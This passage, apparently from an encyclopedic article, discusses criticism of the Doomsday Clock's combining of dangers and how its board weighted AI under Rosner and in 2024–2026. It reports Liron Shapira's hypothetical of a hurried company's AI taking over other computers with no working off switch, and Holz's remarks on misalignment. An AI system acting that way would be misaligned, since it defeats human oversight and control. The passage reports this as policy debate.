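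Someone who joins a consensus agrees that the text is good enough to publish, but need not believe every sentence or think each danger deserves the space it gets. Rosner could have endorsed the 2020 statement even if he found its paragraph on AI too timid, overblown, or outside his competence and best left to Lin and Latiff. Still, he led the board through five announcements without any known public dissent, so he probably didn't think any of its remarks on AI were badly wrong.

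The board Rosner chaired wanted humans to keep control of nuclear weapons, but it would be inaccurate to write that Rosner warned about AI in nuclear command. He did call nuclear weapons and climate change the chief threats himself. His opinion pieces also need careful attribution, because he shared the byline with Krauss in the Washington Post and with Brown at CNN in 2021.

His silence on AI is also hard to interpret. An astrophysicist who serves alongside a cyber scholar and a general has good reason to leave the subject to them, and reporters ask a physics society's president about physics. But chairing the board doesn't require silence on AI. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who later chaired it, discussed AI risk at length in his own name in an interview with Shapira, in *doomsday clock*, after the January 2026 announcement. By then AI was far more capable and far more prominent in public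 debate than in Rosner's day, which may explain more of the contrast than any difference between the two men.

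## Criticism of the Clock's wider scope, and the replies

Most critics of the Clock's wider scope think the Bulletin has combined too many dangers in one measure. Their argument would have some merit even if the board had never mentioned AI. A few critics instead think the board takes AI too lightly, and their complaint is much more relevant to the statements from Rosner's years.

### Adding up unlike dangers

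When midnight meant nuclear war, readers could treat the minutes as shorthand for how close the superpowers were to starting one. The Clock still shows a single quantity but now covers more dangers, so it's harder to know what the minutes measure. A nuclear war could be over within hours, climate change does its damage over decades, and in Rosner's years an AI catastrophe was speculation about systems nobody had built. To combine these dangers properly, the board would need a common unit, such as the probability of catastrophe within a fixed number of years, and it doesn't use one.

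In a January 2016 essay, summarized in the Breakthrough Institute's *Risk and Time in the Anthropocene* (2016), Will Boisvert argued that two minutes to midnight is a fitting metaphor for a nuclear holocaust but "meaningless" for changes in the climate that take decades or centuries. A month later Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the Clock's combining different threats. The phrase "grab bag of threats", often attributed to him, is the reporter's paraphrase in Live Science's *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?* Sandberg himself said more mildly that the Clock was "not an exact measure" and was "combining several things". He also complained that the Bulletin didn't explain how it factored in future risks such as AI, and the board's statements over the next five years didn't explain this either.

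The Bulletin's leaders grant that the dangers differ. In November 2016 Bronson called nuclear weapons and climate change "very different in terms of time scale", in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson’s Interview*. Her defence is that the experts don't add the dangers together. Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026) reprints a 2021 interview in which she described asking them to "set aside all nuance" and decide whether things were getting better or worse. People can often agree on that without agreeing on how much things have changed. But this avoids the problem only when all the dangers are moving in the same direction. If the nuclear danger falls while the climate danger grows, members still have to decide which matters more, which means weighting them, if only in their heads.

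Holz gave a better reply in 2026 to Liron Shapira, the host of the interview show Doom Debates. He argued that the dangers aren't separate. If an AI system in nuclear command hallucinated something and started a nuclear war, he asked, would the cause be the weapons or the AI? Climate change could likewise drive tens of millions of people from their homes, and the resulting conflicts could end in a nuclear war. A separate dial for each danger would not show these links. Holz has been trying to write an equation for the total risk, and he finds that even mild links between the dangers change the answer radically. That is a good reason to consider the dangers together, but also a reason to distrust any total that a committee reaches by discussion, since members who differ slightly about the links should differ a lot about the Clock's time.

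AI played little part in setting the Clock while Rosner was in charge. The dispute in those years over combining different kinds of danger in one Clock was about nuclear weapons and climate change.

### A political signal rather than a measurement

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the Clock as a political stunt. He noted that it stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, but at five minutes in the far calmer 2007. Abe Greenwald made a similar point in Commentary after the 2018 move, writing that the Bulletin had put the hand back by five minutes in 1960, two years before the crisis. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* had criticized the 2015 setting of three minutes, the same as in the mid-1980s, when the world had about sixty thousand nuclear weapons.

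The Federalist (2016) went furthest, accusing scientists of manipulating the public to gain power. It cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who advocated preventive nuclear war and later sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017) gave such critics some support. It said that the words of a single person had "not historically influenced" the setting, yet the board moved the hand partly because of what Donald Trump had said. A year later, an essay reprinted in Scientific American as *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) argued that the new setting undermined the Bulletin's mission of putting events into context. Vaughan (2020), in *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency. Apocalypse Is Not Inevitable*, criticized the 2020 move from the left, saying the switch from minutes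 to seconds suggested that the people in charge had "simply run out of space".

Rabinowitch had answered the point about Cuba long before, writing that the Clock was meant to reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger", not the ups and downs of international politics. A crisis that began and ended between two settings would therefore not move the Clock. This is a reasonable defence of the 1962 setting, but it makes the 2017 move harder to justify, because Trump had been in office for only a few days.

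The Clock's later defenders concede most of the objection but deny that it matters. In January 2018 Krauss, the chair of the sponsors, told The New Republic in *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* that the number was "frankly arbitrary" and that people should watch which way it moved. He also admitted that the board might use smaller steps as midnight approached, because people want some room left before doomsday. In June 2026 Mecklin agreed more bluntly, in Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*, that the Clock was a metaphor, not a scientific calculation. But he said it explained existential risk to very roughly a hundred million people, and he challenged critics to name anything else that could do the same.

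A warning need not be a measurement, but Krauss was inconsistent. In the same interview, he called it significant that the Clock had equalled its closest approach to midnight in 71 years, which compares the arbitrary numbers rather than directions. Most headlines about the Clock since 2018 have made the same comparison.

Sandberg (2015), in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, sketched what a real measurement would involve for nuclear war alone. Suppose that in 1945 every yearly probability of nuclear war between zero and one seemed equally likely. Each year without nuclear war makes the high values less plausible, and after *n* such years the expected probability is 1/(*n* + 2). Seventy years give 1/72, or 1.4% a year, with a 95% range from 0.036% to 5.1%. The top of that range is about 140 times the bottom, even though nuclear war is the best-documented danger the Clock covers. Sandberg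 thought even this estimate misleadingly exact, because the risk changes over time and the assumptions behind the calculation are doubtful. He concluded that the Clock measures its keepers' "strong feeling of urgency", and that such warnings can be useful if they push people to act. Armstrong (2015), in *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking*, counted the lack of real probabilities in the Clock's favour, because they are so hard to estimate. Sandberg's method wouldn't work for AI, because there is no long record of years in which a dangerous system existed and did no harm.

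Repeated warnings can also lose their effect, or persuade people that nothing can be done. Vaughan complained that every clock eventually strikes twelve, so the image makes a political problem look inevitable. "You can't live your life at 3 minutes to midnight," Sandberg told Live Science. *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* (Ball, 2023) compared the Bulletin to someone shouting through a loudhailer that the world is doomed. In 2026 a 404 Media reporter who had watched the ritual for a decade admitted to feeling "numb and cynical". Bronson replied in 2016 that the hand can also move back, and does so when people sign arms control agreements and make climate commitments. That was a good answer at the time, but it becomes less convincing each year because the Bulletin has not moved the hand back since 2010.

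These complaints are about the Clock in general. They don't apply to the board's treatment of AI, because the board never gave AI as a reason for moving the hand under Rosner.

### Diluting the nuclear warning

Pinker had a different worry. In an essay adapted from his book, he wrote that humanity has a finite budget of "resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that listing exotic scenarios alongside nuclear war and climate change "can only dilute the sense of urgency". He argued that people judge small probabilities badly and tend to treat two disasters as equally likely if they can picture both equally well, so they may worry about a film plot as much as about a real arsenal. He also argued that people who conclude that humanity is finished have little reason to make sacrifices to save it.

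Pinker didn't name the Clock in that essay, but he counted AI among the exotic scenarios and compared the fear of it to the panic over the Y2K bug. He thought people who feared a power-hungry AI were confusing intelligence with dominance, two traits that evolution happened to combine in humans. He also dismissed the fear that an AI would cause havoc by single-mindedly pursuing a badly chosen goal, because he found it absurd that engineers clever enough to build such a system would give it control of the universe without testing it.

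Campaigners against nuclear weapons had their own reasons for wanting the Clock to focus on those weapons again. Derek Johnson, then head of the disarmament group Global Zero, praised the people behind the Clock in *Tick Tock Goes the Doomsday Clock* but subtitled his article "It's the weapons, stupid". He feared that readers would look for a safe setting, perhaps ten or twenty minutes, when no setting is safe while the weapons exist. Walsh (2022), in *What the Doomsday Clock is really counting down to*, agreed that the list of human-made risks had grown much longer but argued that nuclear war was still the most pressing.

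The Bulletin published a reply to Pinker by Chivian (2018), a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Chivian mostly attacks Pinker's competence and doesn't address dilution. Bronson had addressed it better before Pinker wrote. She said in 2016 that the newer technologies "don't yet rise to the level" of climate change and nuclear weapons, and the board ranked them that way throughout Rosner's time. She also thought the longer list would help the nuclear cause, because young people would start with pandemics or AI and move from there to nuclear weapons.

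Nobody seems to have tested that prediction. Mecklin told Salon that the Bulletin's reach had grown fifteen- or twentyfold since he became its editor in 2014, which suggests that the wider scope hasn't driven readers away, though it doesn't show what they worry about. The objection is a weak criticism of how Rosner's board treated AI, because AI took up too little of the statements to crowd anything out. A reader of the 2018 text was unlikely to conclude that autonomous weapons mattered as much as North Korea.

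### Too little weight on AI

In 2015, Armstrong had suggested that powerful technology, rather than the dangers that had moved the Clock, might prove humanity's undoing. Shapira made the case at length to Holz in February 2026. He argued that humanity can muddle through with nuclear weapons, because each year will probably pass without a war, but that it would get no second attempt with a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. He imagined a company in a hurry building a system that takes over other computers, and discovering too late that it has no working off switch. His precedent was the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in the 1980s because of a coding mistake and that its author could no longer stop. Shapira put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 50%, but he didn't think the board had ever explicitly acknowledged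 the danger.

Holz more or less conceded this. "We may not explicitly list it," he said, but the board discusses misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend), and it is one reason the board calls AI a growing concern. His own estimate for the same danger was 10% or 20%, with a great deal of uncertainty. He defended the text by saying that the board judges what has happened over the past year and tries not to forecast. He said it can estimate nuclear risk from history, whereas a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI. He also rejected the idea of muddling through with nuclear weapons. He thought the world had been lucky to survive the Cold War and that the odds of survival had perhaps been less than even.

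Holz is persuasive about nuclear weapons, but Shapira has the better argument about the statement's wording, because the board doesn't warn anyone about a danger that it discusses in private and leaves out of its text. If the board was uncertain about the risk, it could have said so in a sentence. When Shapira told Holz that readers wouldn't guess his estimate from the statement, Holz promised to reread it.

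Applying the criticism at full strength to Rosner's board would be unfair, because AI was much less capable then. Holz said that his own number would probably have been different five years earlier. But the idea was already known at the Bulletin. Bronson said in her 2016 interview that the magazine probably wouldn't publish on AI if the subject was driverless cars, and that it became interested when computers might be "recoding themselves and perhaps removing humans from the narrative". Two months later the board published its 2017 statement, in which it used self-driving cars as its example and did not mention computers that recode themselves.

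### AI in the 2024 and 2026 statements

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), the board called the "dramatic advance" of generative AI the most significant development in its field in 2023. It reported that some respected experts now feared existential risks from further progress, while others thought this speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. The board described the matter as "highly contested".

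The board then leaned towards the sceptics, arguing that AI can pose a physical threat only through devices that act on the world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would threaten humanity's existence, but the threat would come "from nuclear weapons, not AI". This is more a choice about which technology to blame than a reassurance, since removing either the missiles or the software would prevent the disaster. The board's next example, a laboratory in which robots coupled to language models had created new materials, was also less than reassuring, because it showed that people were already building the links the board thought AI would need.

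Two weeks after that statement, Bronson told an audience in Chicago that the board was "not yet convinced" AI was an existential threat, and Holz agreed, according to the Chicago Maroon. His estimate of 10% to 20% came two years later.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among the "apocalyptic dangers" that require international cooperation, a clearly more prominent place than AI had under Rosner. It warned that AI could help people design pathogens against which humans have no defence, a risk the board had not linked to AI in his years. It also covered military uses, the tendency of language models to make things up, and AI's amplification of disinformation. The Bulletin's more detailed *Disruptive technologies* (2026) added a warning about opaque AI systems that advise on the use of nuclear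 weapons. The board now agrees that AI deserves more weight, but neither text mentions loss of control, which Shapira considers the worst danger. Holz expected the board to become more specific in the coming years.

Estimates of that danger differed by a factor of a hundred or more in 2026. Shapira cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.1%. Jon Wolfsthal, a member of the board, has praised a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Holz said that problems researchers had predicted were beginning to appear in AI systems, and that he didn't know anyone who wasn't alarmed.

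### What became of the board's requests

Governments have not agreed on binding limits for lethal autonomous weapons, the AI danger that the board named most often under Rosner. Talks at the United Nations began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by January 2026. In 2024 the board noted that 51 states had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous weapon systems within two years. By 2026 the board had stopped calling for action on the subject, and its statement that year mentioned "autonomous systems" only in a list of military uses of AI.

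The 2019 request for a "cooperative system" to manage AI had slightly more success for a time. In 2024 the board welcomed a declaration that 28 countries had endorsed at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union's planned rules, and an executive order by President Biden. Two years later the board reported that the Trump administration had revoked the order, and that the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken its law.

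Human control of nuclear command has come closest to being achieved. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a statement of principle that has no means of verification and does not include Russia. In January 2026 the board was still asking the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". It put the request in its list of actions, which Rosner's board had never done.

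The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has said that a human will always make the final decision but that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that inform it. The board thinks that relying too heavily on such systems would be dangerous even with a human making the final decision, because people can't see how the systems produce their results. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning that software has assembled could comply with the Lima understanding and still have little choice but to trust the software.
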